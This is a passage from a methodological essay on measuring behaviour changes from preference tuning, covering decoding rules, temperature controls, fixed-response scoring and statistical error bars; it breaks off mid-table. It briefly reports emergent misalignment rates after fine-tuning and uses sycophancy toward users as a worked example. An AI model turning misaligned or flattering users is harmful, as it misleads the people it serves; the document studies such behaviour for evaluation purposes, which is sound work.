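*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) examined three models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports material. Each model gave eight answers to each of 168 unrelated prompts at $T = 1$, and the shares of misaligned answers were 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3%, respectively. We can infer almost nothing about the greedy rates from these sampled rates. If a single choice between two tokens determined whether each answer was misaligned, an average of 26.8% would be compatible with any greedy rate from zero to nearly 54%. The greedy rate would be zero if no prompt had a probability of misalignment above one half, and nearly 54% if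 just over half of the prompts were slightly above one half and the rest were at zero.

The same paper also used teacher-forced scoring to compare the probabilities that the base model and the three fine-tuned models assigned to misaligned and aligned responses. For each fine-tuned model, the misaligned response had become more probable relative to the aligned one in nine of ten validation pairs. This shows a shift in probability but not a change in preference, because the aligned response may still be the more probable of the two. The misaligned responses also came from the medical model, so the financial and sports models were scored on texts they might not have generated.

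Comparing rates across papers is harder still. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, point out that the usual rates depend on a small set of questions, the judge and the thresholds for calling an answer misaligned, and may not separate misalignment from a loss of ability. They tested eight models and 13 fine-tuning datasets on eight kinds of misaligned behaviour, and found that models with similar overall rates could behave very differently. A greedy rate from one paper and a sampled rate from another may therefore differ for any of these reasons, even if both papers started from the same model.

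## Designing a comparison that separates probability change from preference change

The right decoding rule for measuring the effect of preference tuning depends on what the evaluator wants to know:

| Question | Decoding rule | Result to report |
|---|---|---|
| How often will users see the behaviour? | The product's own settings, including any cutoff | Average rate per response |
| What does the model answer by default? | Greedy | Share of prompts |
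| How likely is a rare failure? | Sampling at T = 1 without a cutoff, and the product's settings | Probability per response, or the chance of at least one failure in a stated number of tries |
| What did tuning change? | Greedy, sampling at several temperatures, and direct scoring of fixed responses | Both gaps, rank flips and changes in log-odds |

The same model may need different decoding rules for different questions. In *Using LLMs to Model the Beliefs and Preferences of Targeted Populations*, Namikoshi, Filipowicz and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 chat models on a survey of 4,045 people's attitudes to electric cars, then had the models answer as people with given demographic traits. One measure compared the models' answers with the distribution in the whole population, and another compared each answer with the corresponding real person's answer. Changing the temperature improved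 accuracy on one measure but reduced it on the other.

Suppose 60% of people with a certain profile rate electric cars at 80 out of 100 and the other 40% rate them at 20. A model that has learned these frequencies always answers 80 under greedy decoding, with a root-mean-square error of 38 points per person. Sampling raises the error to 42 points but reproduces the split in opinion, which greedy decoding hides.

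If a rare failure consists of one known text, the evaluator can compute its probability without generating anything. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 1 13B the start of a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. Under top-k sampling with $k = 40$, the model continues the passage word for word with probability 0.143. Greedy decoding produces a slightly different continuation, so a greedy test for exact copying would have missed this.

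### The case for each rule

Greedy decoding needs only one response per prompt, adds no sampling noise and should give the same result when someone repeats the test, though in practice results can differ. Joshi and colleagues cite work in which accuracy at temperature 0 varied by double-digit percentages between runs of the same tests, and they note that a provider may replace the model behind an unchanged name. Greedy scores can also vary more between training seeds than sampled scores, as they did for the DeepSeek model in *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts*.

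Sampling is closer to how most people use chat models, and it picks up changes in probability that leave the greedy output unchanged. But sharpening alone can change how often a behaviour appears in the samples.

Dhanakshirur and colleagues argue for both sides in the same paper. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on correct solutions, with and without a penalty on entropy, and scored the results under both rules. The table shows how much the penalty improved the best score on each benchmark:

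| Benchmark | Gain under greedy decoding (points) | Gain under sampling, T = 0.8 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | +9.0 | +19.0 |
| MBPP (short programs) | +4.4 | +10.1 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | +5.2 | +9.8 |

They consider sampling closer to their theory, which concerns the total probability of wrong answers. Yet their main results use greedy decoding, partly because the penalty sharpens the model's output distribution. Comparing samples at a fixed temperature therefore can't show whether the model has learned to avoid wrong answers or just behaves as if sampled at a lower temperature.

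Rescaling the logits never changes the greedy output, so the greedy gains show that the penalty did more than rescale them. The extra gain under sampling could still be mostly sharpening. Neither column alone would have supported both conclusions, which is a good reason to run both decoding rules when studying what training changed.

### Identical conditions

The reference should be the exact model that preference tuning started from, not its base model. Both models need the same prompts, chat template, token limit and grader, and the grader should not be told which model wrote each response.

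Even identical conditions can give a misleading gap. Lin, Fang and Yan (2026), in *Steepest Paths First*, trained Qwen3-0.6B with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, using a template that suppresses written reasoning. They tested it before and after on 250 of the harder problems, with 256 samples each:

| Template and token limit | Before training | After training | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
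| Reasoning suppressed, 8,192 tokens | 25.8% | 62.9% | +37.0 |
| Reasoning allowed, about 16,000 tokens | 61.4% | 68.6% | +7.2 |

The untrained model reaches 61.4% when it has a higher limit and a template that lets it reason. Most of the 37 points therefore come from behaviour the model already had, which training brought out despite the template. An evaluator should repeat the comparison under every template that matters in practice.

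The choice of grader can reverse the sign of a result. Lin and colleagues isolated a small part of the weight changes from training that mainly lengthened responses. Applying only that part raised the model's GSM8K score under a lenient grader but cut it nearly in half under a strict grader that required a particular answer format.

### Four patterns of gaps

With both rules run under the same conditions, each gap is either present or absent. The readings below use $T = 1$ for sampling:

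| Greedy gap | Sampled gap | Simplest reading | Other explanations to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The behaviour's probability changed, and the top response flipped on some prompts | If the signs differ, large changes without flips outweigh small changes with them |
| No | Yes | The probability changed without changing the top response | The model only became sharper, or flips in opposite directions cancelled |
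| Yes | No | Small changes tipped prompts that were close to even | Changes on other prompts cancelled in the average, or repetition loops altered the greedy text |
| No | No | Tuning left the behaviour alone | Changes in opposite directions cancelled under both rules |

Cancellation appears in several rows because a gap is a net figure. If the greedy answer changes towards the behaviour on 12 prompts and away from it on 12 others, the greedy gap is zero even though 24 answers changed. The evaluator should report the number of changes in each direction.

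If a gap is about the same size under greedy and sampled decoding, that is good evidence that the gap does not depend on the decoding rule. Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) report such a gap in *Repetition, Not Length*, which studies text-to-speech models. These models often say a word the wrong number of times when a sentence repeats it many times. They paired each repetitive sentence with a varied one of the same word count. One model's rate of exactly correct output was higher on the varied sentences by 72.2 percentage points under greedy decoding and 75.0 under sampling. The study compares two kinds of text, but the same design, including the matched lengths, can be used to compare two models.

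The patterns can't separate every kind of change, as an invented example shows. A test has five equally common kinds of prompt, each answered "Yes" or "No" in a single token, and the behaviour is again the correction, "No". The table gives its log-odds, with the probability in brackets, for a reference model and three tuned versions:

| Prompt | Reference | Shifted | Sharpened | Reordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
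| 1 | −2.0 (0.12) | −1.5 (0.18) | −4.0 (0.02) | 1.0 (0.73) |
| 2 | 0.4 (0.60) | 0.9 (0.71) | 0.8 (0.69) | −0.4 (0.40) |
| 3 | 0.8 (0.69) | 1.3 (0.79) | 1.6 (0.83) | 0.8 (0.69) |
| 4 | 1.2 (0.77) | 1.7 (0.85) | 2.4 (0.92) | 1.2 (0.77) |
| 5 | 1.6 (0.83) | 2.1 (0.89) | 3.2 (0.96) | 1.6 (0.83) |
| **Sampled rate, T = 1** | 60.2% | 68.3% | 68.4% | 68.5% |
| **Greedy rate** | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The sampled and greedy gaps alone don't show that the three models were tuned differently, because all three have a sampled gap of about 8 points and no greedy gap. Tuning added 0.5 to every log-odds in the shifted model and doubled every log-odds in the sharpened one. In the reordered model, it flipped the top answer on prompts 1 and 2, in opposite directions.

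The difference between shifting and sharpening matters when the prompts change. Suppose users mostly ask questions on which the reference model tends to agree with them, so that its log-odds of correcting them on the five prompts are 2.0, −0.4, −0.8, −1.2 and −1.6. The reference model corrects users 39.8% of the time, the shifted model 49.1% and the sharpened model 31.6%. Sharpening, which looked beneficial on the original test, would make the model more sycophantic in use.

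### Sweeping the temperature

Testing both models at several temperatures, with truncation off, shows whether the gap depends on the one chosen. For the invented models, the $p_T$ formula gives these rates:

| Temperature | Reference | Shifted | Sharpened | Reordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55.1% | 60.6% | 60.2% | 60.1% |
| 1 | 60.2% | 68.3% | 68.4% | 68.5% |
| 0.5 | 68.4% | 75.8% | 75.7% | 78.0% |
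| 0.25 | 75.7% | 79.4% | 79.2% | 82.0% |
| Greedy | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The sharpened model at each temperature matches the reference model at half that temperature, as expected. The reordered model reaches 82% at $T = 0.25$, a rate the reference model does not reach at any temperature. If a tuned model's rates can't be matched by rescaling the reference model's temperature, uniform sharpening does not explain the gap.

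But a match does not prove sharpening. The shifted model stays within half a point of the sharpened one throughout, even though all its log-odds changed by addition. Testing more temperatures does not solve this, because an average over prompts does not show how the log-odds changed for each prompt.

Temperature sweeps of real models can still be informative. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), a base model performed worse at temperatures above 1, as its text became less coherent. The version trained with reinforcement learning stayed fairly stable, a difference that sharpening would produce.

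*One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) reports that models trained only to lower their own entropy lost accuracy on mathematics as the temperature rose, whereas models trained with reinforcement learning often gained accuracy. The paper suggests that this is because reinforcement learning adjusts probabilities according to correct answers, not the model's own confidence. The test temperature would then affect the size of the accuracy gap between two such models, and perhaps which one scores higher.

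Evaluators should keep the results for each temperature separate. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) compared Qwen3-4B with a version trained with reinforcement learning. With more samples at a single temperature, the base model never quite matched the trained one. When a problem counted as solved if any answer at any temperature from 0 to 1.4 was correct, each model failed on three problems. Pooling answers this way shows what a model can do at least once, whereas a behaviour rate measures how often it does it. Pooling would also blur the effect of temperature that the sweep is meant to measure.

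### The matched-temperature control

A sharper test cools the reference model until it is as certain as the tuned one. The procedure has four steps:

1. Measure the tuned model's average next-token entropy at $T = 1$.
2. Find the temperature at which the reference model has the same average entropy.
3. Sample the reference model at that temperature and measure its behaviour rate.
4. Subtract that rate from the tuned model's rate at $T = 1$.

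Sharpening could account for whatever part of the gap disappears. The part that remains needs another explanation. Applied to the invented models, the control gives:

| Tuned model | Matching temperature | Reference rate at that temperature | Tuned rate at T = 1 | Remaining gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted | 0.81 | 62.4% | 68.3% | 5.9 |
| Sharpened | 0.50 | 68.4% | 68.4% | 0 |
| Reordered | 1.22 | 58.4% | 68.5% | 10.1 |

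The control correctly identifies the sharpened model but wrongly attributes about 2 of the shifted model's 8 points to sharpening. Adding 0.5 to the log-odds moved four of the five prompts further from 50%, which lowered the average entropy. The control therefore tends to overstate sharpening when tuning favours a behaviour that was already common. Matching the behaviour rate instead of the entropy would be worse, because setting $T = 0.5$ would reproduce the shifted model's whole gap and all of it would be attributed to sharpening.

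Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Matching*, used the control to compare two methods of supervised fine-tuning on Qwen3-4B-Base. Their own method, SRP-SFT, scored higher than an earlier one, LP-SFT, but also produced a sharper model. They multiplied the LP-SFT model's logits by 1.0993, which matched the average entropies on 998 held-out examples and amounts to lowering the temperature by about 9%:

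| Test | LP-SFT | LP-SFT, entropy matched | SRP-SFT | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 49.6% | 52.0% | 54.6% | 48% |
| Programming | 65.9% | 67.5% | 69.5% | 45% |

According to Wang and colleagues' numbers, sharpening could explain nearly half of the gain but not the rest. They conclude that the gain is not a by-product of sharpening, which is a stronger claim than those numbers support.

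The evaluator can also raise the tuned model's temperature instead of lowering the reference model's. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* did this on AMC23, a set of competition problems. The trained model's entropy was 0.22 at $T = 0.6$ and rose to 0.47 at $T = 0.9$, close to the base model's entropy at $T = 0.6$. But raising the temperature makes incoherent tokens more likely, so lowering the reference model's temperature seems the safer default.

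Entropy can be measured over tokens or over final answers. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) computes token entropy by feeding each response back to the model that generated it and averaging over positions, and answer entropy from how often each final answer occurs in 32 responses. A model that words its reasoning in many ways but always reaches the same answer has high token entropy and zero answer entropy. Temperature acts on token probabilities, so token entropy is the natural quantity to match, but answer entropy is also worth reporting.

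A single temperature also cannot match a model that tuning sharpened unevenly. On GSM8K, *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) found that an instruction-tuned version of Gemma 4 gave its most likely first token an average probability of 0.995, while the base model spread its probability much more widely. A temperature fitted to whole responses could leave the reference model's distribution too spread out at the first token, where a behaviour often begins.

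The control tests only for sharpening of single tokens. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) notes that sharpening whole responses takes more elaborate methods, such as power sampling, which repeatedly revises blocks of text. An evaluator who suspects whole-response sharpening could apply power sampling to the reference model as a second control.

### Scoring fixed responses

Teacher-forced scoring can detect a rank flip directly, so the evaluator doesn't have to infer it from behaviour rates. The evaluator writes two responses to each prompt, one with the behaviour and one without, and keeps their length and wording as similar as possible. The reference and tuned models each score both responses. The difference between a model's two log-probabilities is its log-odds between those texts. If the log-odds have opposite signs in the two models, the ranking has flipped.

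Because both models read the same text, a difference between their predictions can't come from an earlier difference in what they wrote. Wang and colleagues use this to compare how models rank plausible next tokens before and after fine-tuning. At each position in the held-out examples, they took the ten tokens that the original model considered most likely, excluding the correct one, and checked whether fine-tuning reversed the order of each pair. Ordinary fine-tuning reversed 15.4% of the pairs, LP-SFT 7.4% and SRP-SFT 5.7%. They also recorded whether the log-odds of each pair had grown or shrunk, so the same data show both probability changes and reversals.

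The evaluator has to compare the responses' probabilities directly. Chen and colleagues distinguish this from reward accuracy, a common measure for DPO models that compares implicit rewards. Reward accuracy can be perfect even if training never changes which of two responses is more probable.

A prepared pair may not include what the models actually write, so the evaluator can also have both models score each model's greedy response. If each model assigns a higher probability to its own greedy response than to the other's, the change in greedy output reflects a reversal in how the two whole responses are ranked.

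To test whether changes in the top token produce a behaviour, the evaluator can combine the two models. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) did this with Qwen3-4B and a version trained with reinforcement learning. The hybrid sampled from the base model when both models had the same top token, and used the trained model's top token when they differed. With 256 tries at each of 120 competition problems, the hybrid solved 67.5% at least once, while the trained model solved 61.4% at the best of three temperatures.

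Variety helps when a model gets many tries, and sampling from the base model adds variety, so this does not show that the hybrid would do better on a single try. For a preference-tuned model, the relevant comparison would be how often the behaviour appears per response. If the hybrid shows the behaviour about as often as the tuned model does, changes in the top token are enough to explain the gap.

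### The log-odds line

The invented shifted and sharpened models differ in whether tuning added to the log-odds or multiplied them. A plot with one point per prompt makes that visible. The horizontal axis shows the log-odds of the behaviour in the reference model, and the vertical axis shows them in the tuned model. The evaluator then fits a straight line by least squares:

$$\ell^{\text{tuned}} = d + b\,\ell^{\text{ref}}$$

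The intercept $d$ estimates the shift towards the behaviour at a prompt where the reference model was undecided. The slope $b$ estimates sharpening, and a slope below 1 means the model became less certain. If tuning changed nothing, $d = 0$ and $b = 1$. This analysis follows from the algebra of choices between two options, but it isn't an established test, and none of the studies described here used it.

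For the invented models, the fit gives:

| Tuned model | Intercept | Slope | Share of variation the line explains | Rank flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted | 0.5 | 1.0 | 100% | 0 |
| Sharpened | 0 | 2.0 | 100% | 0 |
| Reordered | 0.8 | 0.1 | 4% | 2 |

The line distinguishes the shifted model from the sharpened one, even though their rates were almost identical at every temperature. It fits the reordered model poorly. On its own, the intercept of 0.8 would suggest a general shift towards corrections, but three of the five prompts did not change. The evaluator should therefore look at the plot before trusting the coefficients. Points in the upper left quarter are flips towards the behaviour, and points in the lower right are flips away from it.

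When the line fits, it also predicts which prompts will flip. With a positive intercept, the top answer changes on prompts whose reference log-odds lie between $-d/b$ and 0. A shift of 0.5 with a slope of 1 flips prompts on which the behaviour had a probability between 0.38 and 0.50. None of the five prompts in the original test was in that range. In the set with the signs reversed, the prompt at −0.4 was, so the greedy rate for that set doubles from 20% to 40%.

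The prompts must cover a range of reference log-odds. If every prompt starts at log-odds of 0.4 and ends at 0.8, adding 0.4 and doubling fit the change equally well. To distinguish the two, the comparison should include some prompts on which the reference model rarely shows the behaviour and some on which it usually does.

The coefficients describe the change but do not identify its cause. If raters favour the behaviour equally on every prompt, the optimum of the RLHF objective has a slope of exactly 1 and an intercept equal to the reward advantage divided by $\beta$. A slope above 1 might come from squeezing, or from raters preferring whatever the reference model was already likely to do, in which case tuning fitted the preference data as intended.

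Noise in the reference model's log-odds flattens the slope. If the true log-odds have a variance of 4 across prompts and measurement adds noise with a variance of 1, a true slope of 1 will appear as about 0.8, and the evaluator may think tuning made the model less certain. Exact probabilities avoid this problem, but log-odds estimated from sample counts have a noise variance of roughly $1/(mp(1-p))$ for $m$ samples per prompt, or 0.4 for ten samples at $p = 0.5$. Counts of zero also have no finite log-odds, so rare behaviours need more samples or a statistical model that works with the counts directly.

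### Length, wording and first tokens

Long responses make the log-odds hard to interpret, because a few extra tokens can outweigh any difference in behaviour. Dividing by length is a doubtful fix. Chen and colleagues caution that it is unclear how to sample from length-normalised probabilities. Using pairs of equal length helps, as does estimating the log-odds of the behaviour from graded samples instead of fixed texts.

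Graded samples also account for the many wordings of a behaviour, which a fixed pair ignores. For the *Great Gatsby* passage, the exact text had a probability of 0.143, but three nearly identical continuations, including the exact one, had a total probability of 0.358. Cooper and colleagues adapted beam search to find such variants and add up their probabilities. This gives a guaranteed lower bound on the total and takes about as much compute as drawing 20 samples. The method depends on the variants resembling a known text, so it suits copied passages better than refusals or flattery.

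For short answers, the evaluator can list the variants of each answer. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) adds up the probabilities of a word with and without a capital letter and with and without a leading space. The paper notes that a sentence could also continue in other ways, but reports that instruction-tuned models put almost all their probability on the listed options. This total is worth checking in every test, because if all the variants of "Yes" and "No" have a combined probability of only 0.05, their log-odds are weak evidence of what the model would reply.

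Multiple-choice tests that score only the first token commonly fail this way. Suppose a model gives "A" a probability of 0.002, "B" 0.001, and "I" 0.95, because it is about to refuse. First-token scoring records a preference for A. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token scores badly misrepresented what instruction-tuned models wrote, particularly on sensitive topics where models tend to refuse.

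*Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers were also more robust than first-token answers when researchers altered the questions. The exception was a Mistral model whose first-token and written answers agreed and were about equally robust. An evaluator can therefore use first-token scores if they match the written answers on a sample of prompts, checked separately for the reference and the tuned model. Separate checks are needed because preference tuning often changes how a reply begins, so a scoring method that works before tuning may fail afterwards.

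A large change in the first token may also have little effect on the behaviour. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* forced the Gemma 4 models to begin their answers with less likely tokens. The instruction-tuned model's accuracy stayed nearly the same even when it began with its twentieth most likely token, which had a probability of about 0.0000003. The base model's accuracy fell from 70.0% with its most likely token to 55.3% with its twentieth. The same technique can measure a behaviour that occurs only after rare openings. The evaluator forces each opening, measures the behaviour rate after it, and weights the rates by the openings' probabilities.

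### Closed models and reasoning models

Providers of closed models often withhold logits, which makes teacher-forced scoring impossible. One substitute is to ask the model for its probabilities. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* asked models how likely a traveller was to choose each of 300 airports, and repeated each question up to 20 times. The models were open, but the study was too large to read their logits or sample enough individual choices. The method suits the paper's aim of testing whether the stated distributions were reproducible. It reveals less about behaviour, since a model might state a 30% chance of disagreeing with a user but disagree in 5% of its replies.

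Counting behaviours in repeated samples is more reliable. Some of the analysis works even if the provider hides the temperature, provided that it is the same for both models and no cutoff applies. In a choice between two tokens, a rate that rises from below 50% to above it still indicates a flip. An unknown temperature divides both axes of the log-odds plot by the same number, which leaves the slope unchanged and rescales the intercept without changing its sign. The evaluator can therefore estimate sharpening and the direction of the shift, but not the size of the shift.

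With reasoning models, the probability of an answer depends on the reasoning the model samples. Suppose that a model answers "No" with probability 0.99 after 60% of its chains of reasoning, and with probability 0.01 after the other 40%. The overall probability of "No" is 0.598, although the model is nearly certain after every chain. Scoring the answer after one chain would give 0.99 or 0.01, so the evaluator has to sample many chains and average the probabilities. Averaging the log-odds instead, then converting back to a probability, would give 0.71.

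Tuning may change the reasoning, the answer that follows from it, or both. To separate them, the evaluator can let each model answer after reading the other's reasoning. In this invented example, the figures are rates of correcting the user:

| Reasoning written by | Reference model answers | Tuned model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 30% | 35% |
| Tuned model | 60% | 70% |

Changing only the reasoning produces 30 points of the 40-point gap, and changing only the answering model produces 5. The remaining 5 appear only when both change. Decoding the final answers greedily would not remove the dependence on sampling, because the reasoning chains would still vary.

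Lin and colleagues used a related test to find out what training had changed within the reasoning. They took 193 partial solutions, altered one digit in the last step of each, and had the models continue from there. The untrained model still reached the correct answer 8.8% of the time. After 100 training steps the rate was between 42.9% and 52.6%, depending on the training seed. Since the models continued from the same text, the improvement must come from what the trained model does after the error rather than from better opening steps.

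## How many prompts and samples are needed, and what to report

A measured behaviour rate is uncertain both because the evaluator could have chosen other prompts and because the model could have given other responses to the same prompts. Drawing more samples per prompt reduces only the second kind of uncertainty.

### Prompts and samples

Suppose an evaluator draws $N$ prompts at random and samples $K$ responses to each. If the behaviour has probability $p_i$ on prompt $i$, the share of the $K$ responses that show it has mean $p_i$ and variance $p_i(1-p_i)/K$. The $p_i$ also differ between prompts, with variance $\operatorname{Var}(p)$. The two variances add up, and averaging over $N$ independent prompts divides their sum by $N$:

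$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat R) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(p)}{N} + \frac{\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}{NK}$$

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives this formula for evaluations in general. The standard error is the square root of the variance, and the measured rate lies within about two standard errors of the true rate 95% of the time.

Take $N = 100$, $\operatorname{Var}(p) = 0.04$ and a mean $p(1-p)$ of 0.18, which fits a behaviour rate of about 33%:

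| Samples per prompt | Variance from prompts | Variance from sampling | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.0018 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 0.0004 | 0.00018 | 2.4 |
| Very many | 0.0004 | 0 | 2.0 |

Going from one sample to ten halves the standard error, but further samples can lower it by at most another 0.4 points.

For a fixed number of responses, using more prompts is always better than drawing more samples per prompt, because the sampling term depends only on the total $NK$. With 1,000 responses, the standard error is 2.4 points for 100 prompts with ten samples each and 1.5 points for 1,000 prompts with one sample each.

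Extra samples are worthwhile when prompts take a lot of work to write and check. If a new prompt takes as much work as $c$ responses, the best number of samples per prompt is $\sqrt{c\,\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]/\operatorname{Var}(p)}$. With the figures above, that is about two samples for $c = 1$ and nine or ten for $c = 20$. If the behaviour depends on a single token and the model's probabilities are available, the evaluator can read each $p_i$ directly and needs no samples.

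The evaluator can estimate the standard error without knowing $\operatorname{Var}(p)$ in advance, by dividing the standard deviation of the $N$ observed shares by $\sqrt{N}$. This estimate includes both terms. Treating the 1,000 responses to 100 prompts as independent would give a standard error of 1.5 points, when the correct figure is 2.4.

Treating related prompts as independent also understates the uncertainty. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points after allowing for the shared passages and 0.44 without. (Miller's figures concern related questions, although *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such calculations, attributes the threefold difference to repeated sampling.) *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) estimates its uncertainty by resampling whole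 questions together with all their paraphrases, which avoids treating the paraphrases as independent.

### The uncertainty of a greedy rate

Under greedy decoding, each prompt contributes 0 or 1, so sampling adds no variance, but the choice of prompts still does. A greedy rate $R$ over $N$ prompts has a variance of $R(1-R)/N$. A rate of 30% on 100 prompts has a standard error of 4.6 points, and running the same prompts again does not reduce it.

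Miller therefore advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. Suppose each response depends on one choice between two tokens and the $p_i$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 100 prompts, the greedy rate has a standard error of 5.0 points, the same as with one sample per prompt at $T = 1$. Taking ten samples per prompt would reduce the sampled rate's standard error to 3.2 points, but only adding prompts can reduce the greedy rate's standard error. If the $p_i$ are instead spread evenly between one third and 1, greedy decoding also changes the quantity measured, from 67% to 75%.

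*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found a similar trade-off in real models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. The total noise in comparisons between models was about the same at $T = 0.2$ and $T = 0.8$. At 0.8 most of it came from sampling, which averaging can remove, and at 0.2 most of it came from the choice of questions.

### Two models on the same prompts

Because both models answer the same prompts, the evaluator can subtract their rates prompt by prompt. The standard error of the gap is then the standard deviation of these differences divided by $\sqrt{N}$. Prompts that are easy or hard for both models cancel out, which leaves

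$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{gap}) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(p^{\text{tuned}} - p^{\text{ref}})}{N} + \frac{\mathbb{E}[p^{\text{tuned}}(1-p^{\text{tuned}})] + \mathbb{E}[p^{\text{ref}}(1-p^{\text{ref}})]}{NK}$$

Suppose both models have the variances used above and their $p_i$ have a correlation of 0.8. The differences in $p$ then have a variance of only 0.016. With 100 prompts, the standard errors of the gap, in percentage points, are:

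| Samples per prompt and model | Different prompts for each model | Same prompts, paired |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| Very many | 2.8 | 1.3 |

With one sample per prompt, pairing results by prompt helps little because sampling noise dominates. With ten samples per prompt, a gap of 5 points is statistically significant at the 5% level with pairing but not without it.

Wang reports the same interaction on HumanEval. For models that solve about half of its problems, the smallest significant difference is 11 points with neither pairing nor averaging over samples, 8 with either one alone, and 2 to 4 with both. Closely related models benefit most. For two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, the noise from the choice of questions was about a sixth of the noise from single answers. A tuned model and its reference are also closely related, but all of Wang's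 data are about correctness, so the results may differ for refusals or flattery.

The formula also gives the number of prompts needed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap $\delta$ at the 5% level, Miller's calculation requires

$$N = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{\delta^2}\left(\operatorname{Var}(p^{\text{tuned}} - p^{\text{ref}}) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[p^{\text{tuned}}(1-p^{\text{tuned}})] + \mathbb{E}[p^{\text{ref}}(1-p^{\text{ref}})]}{K}\right)$$

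For the models in the table, measuring a gap of 5 points requires 1,181 prompts with one sample each or 164 prompts with ten samples each.

Under greedy decoding, McNemar's test is the usual paired test. It uses only the prompts on which the behaviour appeared or disappeared, and gives the probability that coin tosses would split them at least as unevenly. Suppose the behaviour appears on 12 of 100 prompts and disappears on 2. The gap is 10 points and the p-value is 0.013. If it appears on 22 and disappears on 12, the gap is still 10 points but the p-value is 0.12.

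If the gap between two models is significant under sampling but not under greedy decoding, the evaluator still has to test whether the two gaps differ. This requires a further paired comparison, in which the evaluator subtracts the greedy difference between the models from the sampled difference for each prompt, then computes the mean and standard error of the results.

Running many tests also produces false positives. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) calculates that testing all six pairs of four equally good models at the 5% level gives a 19% to 26% chance of at least one spurious difference. Testing one gap at many temperatures carries a similar risk, so the evaluator should choose the main comparison in advance.

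### Rare behaviours

If a behaviour never appears in the samples, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, which is wrong. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound, which Scholten and colleagues used for leaks, avoids this. If the behaviour appears in $c$ of $n$ independent samples, the bound is the highest probability of the behaviour at which $c$ or fewer cases would still occur 5% of the time. Statistical software can compute it as the 95% quantile of a beta distribution with parameters $c+1$ and $n-c$.

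For zero cases the bound $u$ has a simple form:

$$(1-u)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad u = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If none of $n = 100$ samples shows the behaviour, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its rate is $u = 2.95\%$, so it could still occur in almost 3% of responses. One case in 100 raises the bound to 4.7%. The evaluator needs about 3,000 samples without a case to lower it to 0.1%.

If the reference model showed the behaviour in 2 of 100 samples and the tuned model in none, the evaluator cannot conclude that tuning removed it.

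The samples must be independent. Suppose that a model always shows the behaviour on 10% of prompts and never on the rest. An evaluator who draws 10 prompts and samples each 10 times has a 35% chance of drawing none of the prompts that trigger the behaviour, and so of never seeing it. Treating the 100 responses as independent would then put the upper bound on the rate at 3%, below the true rate of 10%. Counting prompts instead gives zero cases in 10 and an upper bound of 26%.

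### At least once in k tries

The chance that a behaviour appears at least once in $k$ tries on one prompt is $1-(1-p)^k$. Putting the observed share into this formula gives an estimate that is too low on average. An unbiased estimate from $n$ samples with $c$ cases is

$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The probability of at least one case in $k$ samples is estimated as one minus the share of all possible sets of $k$ collected samples that contain no case. With 2 cases in 20 samples and $k = 5$, 8,568 of the 15,504 possible sets contain no case, so the estimate is 44.7%. Using the observed 10% rate directly would have given $1 - 0.9^5 = 41.0\%$. The estimator needs at least $k$ samples per prompt and works equally well for unwanted behaviours, such as leaks, and for pass@k.

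The evaluator should calculate the chance that the behaviour appears at least once in a given number of tries for each prompt, and then average the results. If half the prompts have a probability of 0.2 per try and the other half zero, the behaviour appears within five tries on 34% of prompts on average. Averaging the per-try probabilities first, to 0.1, would give 41%.

### Why temperature 0 may not repeat exactly

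The formula for a greedy rate assumes that each response is fixed, but rounding differences can change a response between runs, as in the tests of refusals. The rounding depends on the order in which the computer adds numbers. With three significant digits, adding $1{,}000 + 4 + 4$ from left to right gives 1,000, because each 4 is lost to rounding, but adding the two fours first gives 1,010.

Greedy decoding can give different outputs for the same prompt mainly because of the batching of requests described earlier, since the batch size changes with the load on the server. A common explanation is that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) argues that this is mostly wrong for language models, because the same matrix multiplication on the same data gives identical results every time.

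To measure the effect, the lab asked Qwen3-235B the same question about Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 distinct responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

The number format matters too. BF16 and FP16 are 16-bit formats, of which BF16 is the coarser, and FP32 uses 32 bits. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran greedy decoding in twelve set-ups that differed in the type and number of graphics processors and in batch size. The standard deviation of accuracy across the set-ups, in percentage points, was:

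| Model | Test | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
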